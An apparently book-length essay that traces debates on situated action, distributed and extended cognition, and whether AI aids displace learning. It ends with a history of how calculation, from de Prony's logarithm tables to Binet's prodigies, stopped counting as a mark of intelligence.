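Herbert Simon, who had helped to found information-processing psychology, defended it with his colleague Alonso Vera in *Situated Action* (1993), arguing that Suchman and others had attacked a caricature. They defined a symbol as a pattern that can stand for something, and a symbol system as a system that turns what it senses into symbols, processes them and turns the results into action. Such a system doesn't need a complete plan, a full internal picture of the world or awareness of what it is doing. When the road curves left, an experienced driver turns left without thinking about the steering wheel. Vera and Simon described this as a rule linking a symbol for the curve to a symbol for the turn.

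In her 1987 book, Suchman wrote that a canoeist may plan a route through rapids but will abandon the plan and rely on skill once the canoe is in the water. Vera and Simon thought experienced canoeists would find this absurd, and noted that stunt performers often say 99 per cent of the work is planning. They argued that most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information. A good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe goes off course.

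They supported this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One program solves it by keeping a list of goals in memory and never looks at the pegs. If someone moved a disc while it was working, it would fail. A second program keeps no such list, and repeats a simple procedure:

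- Find the largest disc that is not yet on the target peg, and move it there if the rules allow.
- Otherwise, find the largest disc in the way, and try to move that one to the remaining peg instead.
- If that disc is blocked too, do the same for whatever blocks it. After each move, look again and start over.

Three discs start on peg A, and the target is peg C. The large disc can't move because the middle one is on top of it, and the middle one can't go to B because the small one is on top of that. So the small disc goes to C. The program checks the positions again, and the middle disc can now go to B. The small disc is then in the way on C, so it goes to B, and the large disc moves to C. Three more moves finish the puzzle, for a total of seven, the fewest possible. If someone interferes, the program continues from the new position.

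This program responds to circumstances and is made entirely of symbols, so it is a counterexample to the claim that situated action can't be symbolic. Vera and Simon added that people new to the Tower of Hanoi often use a version of this looking strategy, and tend to plan more as they improve. This fits poorly with Suchman's view that skilled activity usually runs smoothly without explicit rules, and that people formulate rules mainly when something goes wrong. But nothing unexpected happens in the puzzle unless an experimenter interferes, so planning is more useful there than in traffic or on a river.

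Suchman replied in the same issue, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). The two sides were closer on plans than the dispute suggests. Suchman had already argued in her thesis that plans are among the things people use when they act, but do not determine what they do. Anyone who describes a plan as a strategy that leaves each step to current circumstances accepts much of this. Her criticism of systems like PLANEX still stands, because PLANEX had no such strategy and tracked its plan more closely than it tracked its robot.

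The remaining disagreement was about what happens in the brain. In a separate reply, Clancey (1993) accused Vera and Simon of a category error for assuming that processes in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read. Vera and Simon's position is also hard to test, because they defined symbols so broadly that they counted even the neural network that steered Navlab, an experimental driverless vehicle, as symbolic. If almost any system that senses and responds counts as a symbol system, then being able to describe situated action in symbols is weak evidence about how people do it.

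### Programs that bring assumptions to light

Philip Agre, who trained in computer science at MIT and later moved to the social sciences, tested ideas about everyday activity by building programs. An assumption about how people deal with the world can stay vague in conversation, but a programmer has to decide exactly what the program will store about each object and when to update that information. Difficulties with the program can then expose an assumption that nobody had noticed.

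Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi in 1987 to play a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and the penguin can kick the blocks at them. A conventional planner would have given each bee a name and a position, and revised its plan whenever the bees changed direction. Pengi's rules instead refer to things by their role in the action, such as "the bee that is chasing me", so the same rule applies if a different bee takes up the chase. The program showed that playing the game does not require a plan or a complete map of named objects.

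Vera and Simon replied that "the bee that is chasing me" is a perfectly good symbol, like "the largest disc not yet on the target peg". They also pointed out that the game is easy in important ways, since the whole maze is visible and the player controls only one figure, and that Pengi needs a rule in advance for every situation it can meet. These are good reasons to doubt that programs like Pengi could manage long or complicated tasks. But what Pengi showed about its own game still holds, and Vera and Simon's disc-moving program supports the same point.

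Agre wanted to do more than improve game-playing programs. In *Computation and Human Experience*, he argued that the founders of computational psychology had reworked the philosophy of René Descartes by treating the mind, which Descartes thought contemplated mathematics, as itself mathematical. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, describes Agre as treating AI as a form of philosophy expressed in mathematics and shaped by metaphors that researchers had inherited but did not need. Agre drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's distinction between equipment in use and equipment as an object of inspection. A blind man walking with a cane notices the kerb, not the cane, but if asked about the cane, he can say that it is light, smooth and about three feet long. Similarly, "the bee that is chasing me" picks out a bee by what the player is doing, whereas a list of numbered bees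 treats them as objects of inspection.

### Golf swings and love letters

In *The Shape of Actions*, the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch (1999) ask which human actions a machine can reproduce. They distinguish mimeomorphic actions, which people try to carry out with the same behaviour in similar situations, from polimorphic actions, whose behaviour people expect to vary with the social context. Their example of the first is swinging a golf club, since a golfer would be delighted to repeat a perfect swing exactly. Their example of the second is writing a love letter, since someone who sent the same letter every month would soon fail to express love.

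An action can vary without being polimorphic. Suchman cites the computer scientist James Allen's example of turning on a light, which may mean flipping a switch, tightening a bulb or, in an old house, hitting the wall. The behaviour changes with the wiring. Writing a love letter is polimorphic because the letter has to suit the relationship, and only someone who understands how people in that community treat one another can tell what would be touching and what would be insulting.

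Collins and Kusch held that machines cannot act, but can mimic mimeomorphic actions. This would explain why calculation was so easy to mechanise, since Turing's human computer takes the same step whenever the symbols and the state of mind are the same. Collins and Kusch did not think machines could mimic all such actions. *Ways of going on an analysis of skill applied to medical practice* says that some are too complicated to mechanise, and warns against confusing these with actions that require socialisation, which means growing into a community's way of life. A robot's failure at golf would therefore not show that golf requires social understanding.

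Language models have undermined the claim that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions. A model asked for a love letter will write a different one if the user mentions a long marriage and a recent quarrel than if the romance is new, and the letter will usually be suitable. Collins and Kusch's further claim, that machines do not act, could survive this, since on that view the model produces a text and the person who sends it performs the act. But no improvement in the letters could count against this claim, so it can't be used to predict what machines will fail to do.

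The claim about socialisation needs amending rather than abandoning. Language models have not grown up in a community, but they have learned from an enormous amount of text by people who have. Either writing conveys much of what socialisation teaches, or models will make mistakes where few people have written anything down, as with a family's private jokes or the unspoken customs of a small workplace. Their success with common kinds of letter doesn't show which is true, because those kinds are the best documented.

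### Agents that respond to results

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Many agents write a plan first and revise it as results come in. This approach is closer to Vera and Simon's strategies than to Shakey's finished plan, and it fits Suchman's view that a plan is an aid to action. These agents show that engineers can build useful planners without treating the plan as a complete description of the action, but they do not show that people work in the same way.

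Vera and Simon also claimed that the goals of Suchman and her allies "can be attained only within the framework of symbolic systems". Language models store what they have learned in billions of numbers, and nobody writes them a rule for each situation. If these networks count as symbol systems, as Vera and Simon thought Navlab's networks did, language models don't contradict the claim, but the claim rules out very little. If they don't count, agents built on them that respond to changing results are a counterexample.

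Suchman's objection to listing background knowledge has held up well. Current models readily interpret the secretary's question about the next ten minutes, and they learned to do so from text, without anyone completing the list. But their success also counts against the idea that a machine must lack this background because nobody can write it all down as facts.

Today's models would also be more helpful to the copier's confused users. A user could ask which part was the document cover, or send a photograph, and get a useful answer. But models would still need access to the situation. If the pair had closed the whole unit and typed that they had closed the document cover, a model with only their words would have had no sign of the mistake.

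Even a program that can ask questions may not be able to tell when it should. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversational program ELIZA in the 1960s, noted that it worked by concealing its lack of understanding. It could imitate a therapist because people assumed that a puzzling reply had some purpose. He thought that to converse effectively, a program would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them. A fluent answer from a language model can hide a misunderstanding just as well. In Guiomar and colleagues' four-button game, the leading models were worse than people at choosing what to find out next. The copier's users made such a choice when they went back, opened the unit again and looked for something that could slide.

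## Computers as parts of human thinking

Suchman filmed people thinking about a machine they did not understand. People who know their equipment well think with it, and some theories count the equipment as part of the thinking. On these theories, a computer can matter to the mind without resembling or competing with it, as a calendar or shopping list does. In a note that Cole (1996) circulated as *Hutchins/Cog Artifacts*, the American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins listed the computer and a string tied round a finger as "cognitive artifacts", physical objects that people make to aid cognition.

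### How a navigation team finds its ship

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the navigation team of a warship as a single system that computes and thinks. This is distributed cognition, the view that a system of people and tools, rather than one person, does some of our thinking.

Near land, the team fixed the ship's position about every three minutes, as Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe in *Review Symposium*. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, found landmarks through a sighting device and read each one's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They telephoned the numbers to a recorder, who logged them and repeated them aloud. The plotter set each number on a protractor with a long arm, laid the arm across the landmark's symbol on the chart and drew a line on which the ship had to be.

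Suppose a lighthouse bears 000, due north, from a ship. The ship is then on the line that runs south from the lighthouse. If a tower bears 090, due east, the ship is also on the line that runs west from the tower, so it must be where the two lines cross. A chimney 1,000 yards north and 1,000 yards east of that point should bear 045. If the bearing taker reports 047 by mistake, the third line misses the crossing, and the three lines form a triangle whose two shorter sides are about 70 yards long. A large triangle means something has gone wrong, and Hutchins notes in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the triangle's size.

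No member of the team works out the ship's position alone. A bearing taker only has to recognise a landmark and read a number at the right moment, and does not need to know where the ship is. The plotter can draw the lines without looking at the coast. In a passage that Blomberg quotes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins wrote that each step is trivial for the person who performs it, but that the steps compute the position when done in the right order. The plotter sees the answer first because he does the last step, but he depends on the others' numbers and on a chart that somebody else surveyed. The team also detects errors that its members would miss alone. A bearing taker who misreads the scale does not notice the mistake, and the plotter can see it only because he has all three lines.

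Hutchins argued that a tool gives its user a different, easier problem rather than strengthening the user's abilities. A ship's speed in knots, for example, is the number of nautical miles it covers in an hour, and a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards. If two positions three minutes apart are 1,500 yards apart, the speed is 1,500 × 20 / 2,025, or 14.8 knots. Navigators instead set dividers to the distance between the positions, hold them against a scale of yards, read 1500 and drop the last two zeros to get 15. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is about a twentieth of a nautical mile. The navigator only has to measure and read, because whoever devised the method did the division in advance.

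Sharing the work does not always help. Hutchins simulated groups of small neural networks and was surprised to find that more communication was not always better. Members that share their first impressions too readily can all settle on the same mistake, even if each would have corrected it after getting more evidence.

Critics have asked whether calling all this "thinking" adds anything. Graham Button (1997), a sociologist at Xerox, admired Hutchins's account of navigation but argued in his *Book Review* that it would lose nothing without the vocabulary of cognitive science. He thought Hutchins had taken a mistaken picture of the mind as a computer and extended it to society. According to Blomberg, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that the team computes but think cognition happens only in its members' brains.

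The triangle and the simulations answer part of Button's objection. Both concern abilities a group has because of how its members pass information, which a description of each person's duties would not reveal. They don't answer Adams and Aizawa, who could accept every result and still call what the group does computation rather than thinking.

### Turing's person and the paper

Hutchins also reinterpreted Turing's 1936 machine, treating the human computer's paper as being as important as the person. When someone adds one to a whole number, the page holds all the digits, and the person only has to remember whether there is still a one to carry. The ability to add one to a number of any length therefore belongs to the person and the page together.

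When psychologists later took the computer as a model of the mind, they put the whole arrangement inside the head, with the page as a memory full of symbols. Hutchins calls this a category error, because it mistakes what a person can do with the help of other people and things for a property of what is inside the person. In a summary for his students, *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9* (UC San Diego), he blames the error for the belief that symbols in the head are the basic machinery of thought. On this view, computers are a fairly good model of societies with written symbols but a poor model of individual minds. In *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Wells built a theory on a similar reading, in which the surroundings correspond to Turing's tape and the brain only to the part of the machine that reads and writes on it.

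The hardest fact for Hutchins to explain is that people can also calculate with their eyes shut. Anyone who adds 27 and 48 without paper has to keep a partial result in their head. Turing's description of a human computer included states of mind as well as a page. Simon and Newell relied on records of people thinking aloud as well as on the analogy with machines. A theory that started as a description of a person with paper could still be true of the person alone.

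Not all thinking can have started outside the head. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose ideas Hutchins built on, held that higher mental abilities begin as relations between people. The Bactra Review's review of *Cognition in the Wild* objects that a child already needs many mental abilities to take part in such a relation.

Hutchins's answer to the example of mental arithmetic was that, as a person develops, "symbols are in the world first and only later in the head". Children count on their fingers and write sums before they can do them silently. Hutchins thus concedes that some symbols do end up in the head, so the dispute becomes about how many and how early. His view is still a good warning to psychologists about method. Nearly every adult can add Turing's 34957 and 70764 on paper, but few can do it reliably without, so a psychologist who saw only the written answers would conclude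 that people did in their heads work that depends on the page.

### Otto's notebook

While Hutchins started with a team, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers started with one person in "The Extended Mind", a 1998 article that Clark (2008) reprinted in *Supersizing the mind*. One of their examples was Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in imagination takes a player about a second, while turning it on the screen by pressing a button takes about a third of a second. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argued that if a chip in the brain turned the shape just as the button does, we would call that thinking. They proposed the parity principle, under which something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside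 the head.

Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, which he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

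One could instead say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers replied that this adds a needless step to the explanation. Nobody says that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, though the same reasoning would allow it.

To avoid counting every telephone directory as part of its owner's mind, they set conditions:

- Otto has the notebook with him constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
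- He can get the information from it without difficulty.
- He accepts what it contains automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously accepted information for it to count as a belief, because people can acquire beliefs without doing so. Without that condition, though, a reliable encyclopaedia on a phone might give its owner millions of beliefs about subjects they have never considered.

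Adams and Aizawa object that being coupled to a thing does not make it part of your mind. In their example, someone asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and is told that it was coupled to a mathematician. They say that thoughts, unlike ink on a page, mean something without people having to agree on the meaning, and that a process needs this kind of content to count as cognition. Human memory also has features that a notebook lacks, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best.

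Clark replied that he had never claimed coupling makes a pencil think. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and the question is whether the pencil or the neuron is part of a larger system that does. Coupling matters, he argued, because it lets the notebook serve as a memory. He also thought the differences between the notebook and human memory were weak evidence against counting it as one, since a Martian who remembered every item on a list equally well would still be remembering. Later defenders went further. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of the theory, in which outside aids matter because they complement the brain by doing what it does badly.

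The Martian example answers the objection about lists, but I think the second wave weakens the original argument. The parity principle supported Otto's case through a likeness between his notebook and Inga's memory. If things without such a likeness can also count as parts of the mind, something else has to separate them from useful tools. Close coupling is the obvious candidate, but then Adams and Aizawa's objection applies again. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed a simpler alternative, that thinking happens in the head but depends heavily on its surroundings. Both views predict that Otto will get lost if he loses his notebook, so we cannot use his behaviour to choose between them.

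### From notebooks to generative AI

In a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Clark applied the idea of the extended mind to generative AI, which produces text or images on request. He argued that building hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources is part of human nature. He compared present worries about AI with a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a king fears that writing will make people forgetful. He also pointed to Go players, whose play became more inventive after programs surpassed them. He did not think every use of AI is harmless, and said people will have to learn when to trust these systems, as they already must with their own memories.

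A chatbot fits the 1998 conditions less well than the notebook does. Otto's notebook contains what Otto put there, whereas a chatbot composes answers that its user has never seen or accepted. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* gives the example of a response that leads a student to reframe a problem or reconsider an assumption, which no notebook could do. It is also unwise to automatically accept answers from a system that is sometimes confidently wrong. If Clark advises people to check the answers, he is asking them to break one of the conditions that made the notebook part of Otto's mind. An assistant that stores a person's own notes and returns them on request comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

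Clark still treats the brain as the essential core of the system, at least for now. Hutchins (2011), in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, suggests dropping this assumption. On the warship, rank, training and the order of the procedure coordinated the work, and no single brain was at its centre.

### Relations between artefacts and mental work

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, focuses on whether a particular aid is good for the person who uses it, which neither theory addresses. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as a relation in which artefacts appear to do some part of human cognitive labour. The test is whether a person would otherwise have had to do the mental work. A pocket calculator passes, and so does an alarm clock, because people in industrial Britain once paid a "knocker-upper" to wake them.

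Guest divides these relations into enhancement, which is beneficial, replacement, which is neutral, and displacement, which is harmful.

| Artefact | Human work it appears to do | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Mental arithmetic | Enhancement | Its user gains a new skill, and it calculates nothing without a skilled user |
| Camera | Seeing | Enhancement | Its users see as well as before, and photographs help them remember |
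| Alarm clock | Waking people | Replacement | It does the job, but cannot make sure that the sleeper gets up |
| Calculator, for an adult | Arithmetic | Replacement | An adult who can already add does not forget how |
| Calculator, for a child who cannot add | Arithmetic | Displacement | The child avoids learning to add |
| Language model | Writing an essay | Displacement | The user supplies only a prompt, and the work of many other people is hidden |

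The definition is so broad that it counts an alarm clock as AI. Guest made it broad deliberately, so that people would judge a chatbot by the same questions as any earlier device. The two entries for the calculator show the advantage of judging relations between people and devices, because the same calculator is harmless to one person and harmful to another.

Guest doesn't apply this lesson to language models. She labels their effect on essay writing displacement, whoever uses them. But an editor who asks a model to find the weak points in a finished draft is in a different position from a student who hands in the model's essay, just as the adult with a calculator is from the child. Her labels also combine several harms. She argues that electronic computers displaced the human computers partly because history then forgot the women who had done the work. But the alarm clock also eliminated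 Mary Smith's job, and Guest calls that neutral. The label is easiest to test when it concerns the user's own skills, because researchers can measure those in an experiment.

### What people can do after the help is gone

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether using AI affects critical thinking. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* links the two through students' skill at handling AI feedback, but the researchers surveyed the students only once, so the link may exist because good critical thinkers use AI better. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who gets the AI.

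Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the most informative experiment of this kind in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes, some also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version that gave hints instead of full answers. The table gives the average results, with the books-and-notes classes set at 100.

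| Help during practice | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor chatbot | 227 | No clear difference from books and notes |

The students with the ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but 17 per cent worse afterwards, than students who had never had it. They did not think they had learned less. Many had used it to get answers, which fits Guest's label. The tutor largely removed the harm, so whether the label applies depends on the design of the chatbot and not only on the technology.

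The experiment leaves some doubt about why the tutor was safer. Both versions used GPT-4, but the ordinary one solved only about half of the problems correctly. The researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions and told it not to reveal them, so either the solutions or the instruction could explain the result. The experiment also took place in one school, and its exams came right after practice, so they could not show what students remembered months later.

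Wrong answers from the AI are a less likely explanation for the results of a smaller experiment. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in research for the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code for the whole task. In a quiz immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, this half averaged 50 per cent and the other half 67 per cent. The programmers with the assistant had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who handed over the work, but they had chosen how to use it, so their better scores may reflect other differences between the programmers.

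Both experiments measured how well people learned something new. They don't show that people lose skills they already have, and Guest's example of an adult with a calculator is a reason not to assume that they do. The results do support designing AI for understanding as well as speed, as Sarkar (2025), a researcher at Microsoft, recommends in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*.

### Whose thinking was it?

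Suppose one of the Turkish students gets a practice problem right with the ordinary chatbot and fails a similar one in the exam. For Hutchins, the practice answer came from a system made up of the student and the chatbot, and the exam tested a different system, the student with a pencil, so the two scores do not conflict. Treating the practice score as a measure of the student would repeat the mistake he accused psychologists of making with Turing's machine.

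By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the practice answer was not the student's own thinking, because the chatbot was available for only a few sessions and the student had never accepted what it contained. A person who relied for years on an assistant full of their own notes would be in Otto's position. Clark and Chalmers concluded from such cases that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, an exam that took away this person's assistant would test them with part of their memory missing. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert would say that the student did all of the thinking during practice, however little, and that the chatbot only supplied something to read.

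Guest would look for the other people involved. The chatbot's answer depends on the people who wrote the text the model learned from and on low-paid workers who corrected its output, and the student sees none of them. Older aids also depend on people their users don't see. In the symposium on Hutchins's book, the French sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that the engineers and cartographers who made the charts had also put up landmarks for navigators to sight. The plotter on the warship was using their thinking too, but a chart usually names the office that published it, and a chatbot's answer seldom shows whose work it draws on.

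Suppose a student rejects a chatbot's first answer, asks for another method and corrects one of its steps. It is hard to say whether the solution is the student's own thinking, because the student chose the method but did not come up with it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes.

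## How calculation stopped counting as a mark of intelligence

Turing expected people's idea of thinking to change as machines improved. In one form of this change, reclassification, an activity stops counting as a mark of thought once a machine can do it. Calculation is the best-documented case. Educated Europeans of the eighteenth century admired quick mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but by the early twentieth century many saw it as a knack, or as dull work for low-paid clerks. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, a 2017 lecture by the historian of science Lorraine Daston, dates this shift to roughly 1800–1970. Machines contributed to it, but the order of events suggests that they did not start it.

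### Calculation as a sign of genius

Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère all calculated brilliantly as children and became celebrated mathematicians, and people told stories of their early feats as the first signs of genius. In the best-known story, which may be a legend, a teacher told Gauss's class to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss answered almost at once, with hardly any adding, because he saw that the numbers form 50 pairs that each sum to 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), which makes 5,050. Finding this short cut took a different ability from adding a hundred numbers quickly, but admirers of prodigies had little reason to separate the two.

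Some philosophers also described thinking as a kind of calculation. According to *Computers* (Gigerenzer, 2015), French thinkers such as Condillac, d'Alembert and Condorcet held that a healthy mind constantly breaks ideas and sensations into their smallest parts, compares them and arranges them in new combinations. On this view, a person gifted at calculation was unusually good at something every healthy mind does.

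The French mathematician Blaise Pascal built an arithmetical machine in the 1640s, but he did not think it reasoned. Dear (2010) explains in *Divine Illumination, Mechanical Calculators, and the Roots of Modern Reason* that most philosophers of Pascal's century thought reasoning starts from insights people owe to God. For Pascal, a reasoning machine was therefore a contradiction in terms. In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took nearly the opposite view and wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning".

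### De Prony's logarithm factory

In 1791 the engineer Gaspard de Prony became director of France's national land survey. The revolutionary government was introducing decimal measures, including a right angle divided into 100 parts instead of 90, which required new trigonometric tables. Astronomers and surveyors also needed tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. De Prony's instructions were to produce the greatest monument to calculation ever made or even conceived, and he doubted he would live to finish it by the usual methods.

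He described his solution in an 1824 speech, available in English as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. In a second-hand bookshop he had opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour, which explains how much faster workers make pins when each does only one or two steps. He decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins", and divided his staff into three sections:

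- Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated a few fundamental numbers.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out the top line of each sheet.
- Seventy or eighty others filled in the remaining 99 lines by adding and subtracting. They needed only the first two rules of arithmetic and legible handwriting, and many had joined to find a refuge from the political dangers of the Revolution.

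The third section didn't need to multiply because de Prony used the method of differences. For example, the differences between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each is 2 more than the one before. This second difference is always 2, so the next square is 16 + 7 + 2 = 25.

| Square | Difference from the previous square | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 25 | 9 | 2 |
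| 36 | 11 | 2 |

A worker given only the top line can produce the others. Adding 2 to 5 gives 7, and adding 7 to 9 gives 16. Repeating these two steps on each new line gives every later square.

No column of differences between logarithms is exactly constant, but each column changes much more slowly than the one before it. Near 100,000, a worker can treat the fourth differences as constant for a whole sheet. If the differences carry enough digits, the last logarithm on the sheet will be wrong by less than one unit in the sixteenth decimal place, and de Prony needed only 14 places. The second section calculated a new top line for each sheet, so these small errors did not build up from one sheet to the next. A slip in addition was more serious because it spoiled every line below it, so de Prony had all the work done twice.

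He said each member of the third section did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. In less than two years the three sections produced about 2,300,000 numbers, of which at most 1 per cent came directly from formulas. He noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence", whose existence he called almost automatic.

### Babbage's inference

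Babbage, who later planned the Analytical Engine, often repeated this remark. In 1822 he proposed that a machine could replace the third section, so that people would only have to copy down its results. He called it the Difference Engine, after the method of differences. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he explained the principle with linked clocks, one of which points to each square in turn. The first model of his engine could do this for numbers of up to three figures.

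Babbage wrote that the work of de Prony's third section "may almost be termed mechanical", although its members had done it by hand with quill pens. He also argued that dividing work into steps lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. This applies to mental work as much as to making pins, so an employer can avoid paying an accomplished mathematician to do simple sums.

Daston sums up his inference in a question: if mindless labourers could calculate so reliably, why not replace them with mindless machines? The evidence about the labourers is thin. De Prony gave no count of errors and did not say how he judged anyone's intelligence. His figures don't fit together well either. At 900 sums a day each, seventy people would have needed about 75 working days to produce 2,300,000 numbers twice, but the project took many times longer. Perhaps preparing and checking the sheets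 took most of the time, or perhaps, after thirty years, he remembered the daily totals as higher than they were.

Babbage's conclusion was still right, because a fixed rule determines every step of the third section's work, as Turing later argued about the human computer. A machine could do that work even if the people who made the fewest errors had all been geniuses. De Prony's remark gave people a reason to associate accurate calculation with a dull mind, but it did not make calculation easier to mechanise.

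Daston argues that the second section deserves more attention than the third. The second section's members turned difficult formulas into thousands of simple additions, which was close to programming. Organising calculation this way took a good deal of what she calls analytical intelligence, even as doing the sums lost prestige.

### Cheap calculators came before machines

Calculating machines probably did not cause the reclassification, because it began before they were widely used. Hardly any office had one when Babbage described calculation as almost mechanical. Pascal had tried to sell his without much success, and later inventors' machines were expensive and unreliable. The first robust one, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers sold only 500 between 1821 and 1865, and it did not come into wide use until the 1870s. Even then, the insurance companies that bought most of them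 complained that they often broke down. Babbage never finished the Difference Engine. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, built a working machine of the same kind in 1853, but nobody mass-produced it.

By then employers had been dividing calculation among low-paid workers for decades. Gigerenzer therefore attributes the change to the division of labour that began around 1800, after which people associated great skill at mental arithmetic with the "idiot savant" rather than the genius. Gigerenzer and Goldstein agree that de Prony's demonstration led people to see calculation as mechanical work rather than a sign of intelligence, and think the story of Gauss's brilliance was one of the last of its kind.

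The division of labour came early enough to be the cause, but it took effect slowly. In 1838 the seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin started work as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. He worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, with an hour for dinner, filling in printed forms that broke the calculation of Mercury's position into steps. This was divided labour, and the youngest computers earned little. But Dunkin also took his turn observing the stars at night, and he later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Daston concludes that calculation at Greenwich had not yet become mechanical, even figuratively. Her evidence that calculating prodigies had lost their prestige comes from the late nineteenth century, when machines were spreading.

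The idea that calculation is mechanical therefore came from De Prony's project, but it took much longer to change what people admired. Machines probably helped the idea spread, though their effect is hard to separate from that of cheap labour because offices often adopted both together. In 1930 Leslie Comrie, superintendent of Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for navigators, wanted to replace "old-time highly-paid computers", who often worked at home, with low-paid juniors using machines. He hired about half a dozen unmarried women who had passed an examination that included arithmetic and mathematics.

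One man used to calculate the times when the Moon crosses the meridian, the north-south line through the sky overhead. His only instruction was "Do the Moon Transit", and he delivered the results four or five months later. Comrie divided this job among six or seven people, using 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The new methods cost at least 20 per cent less, although preparing the work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole job. By this time, a visitor to the office would have seen machines doing arithmetic and poorly paid women operating them, and either could have lowered the visitor's opinion of the work.

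### Prodigies and cashiers

Psychologists also began to study the prodigies themselves. In an 1891 survey, the American psychologist Edward Scripture described Jedediah Buxton, a labourer from eighteenth-century Derbyshire who could not write his own name. Buxton had learned the multiplication table in his youth and memorised a few useful numbers, such as the minutes in a year and the hair's-breadths in a mile. In ordinary matters, he seemed less intelligent than most people.

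Buxton lived before de Prony's tables, so people could already have known that a brilliant calculator need not be a brilliant thinker. Part of what changed between the eighteenth century and the nineteenth was which prodigies people treated as typical, from Euler, whose example could be used to link the two abilities, to Buxton, whose example could be used to separate them.

In the 1890s Alfred Binet, a French psychologist who later helped to devise the first intelligence test, ran a long series of laboratory tests on two calculating prodigies, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi. He concluded from these tests and older accounts that such people formed a "natural family" who came from poor homes with no history of the talent, showed it early, and were otherwise unremarkable or even backward. He compared the adults to children who did not age.

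Binet also set up a contest between one of the prodigies and four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store, whose job was to add up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits. A cashier multiplying 638 by 7 needs to remember only a running total, but to multiply 638 by 457, they have to work out 4,466, 31,900 and 255,200, keep all three in mind, and add them. Binet concluded that the prodigies' remarkable gifts were memory and "force of attention" for numbers.

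The contest involved only a handful of people, but it shows that daily practice could bring a shop worker close to a prodigy, at least on short problems. Binet's claim about the natural family is weaker. To explain how Gauss, a prodigy, became a great mathematician, he said that Gauss had lost his calculating powers as his genius matured. If every prodigy who becomes a great mathematician is treated as an exception, no example can count against the claim.

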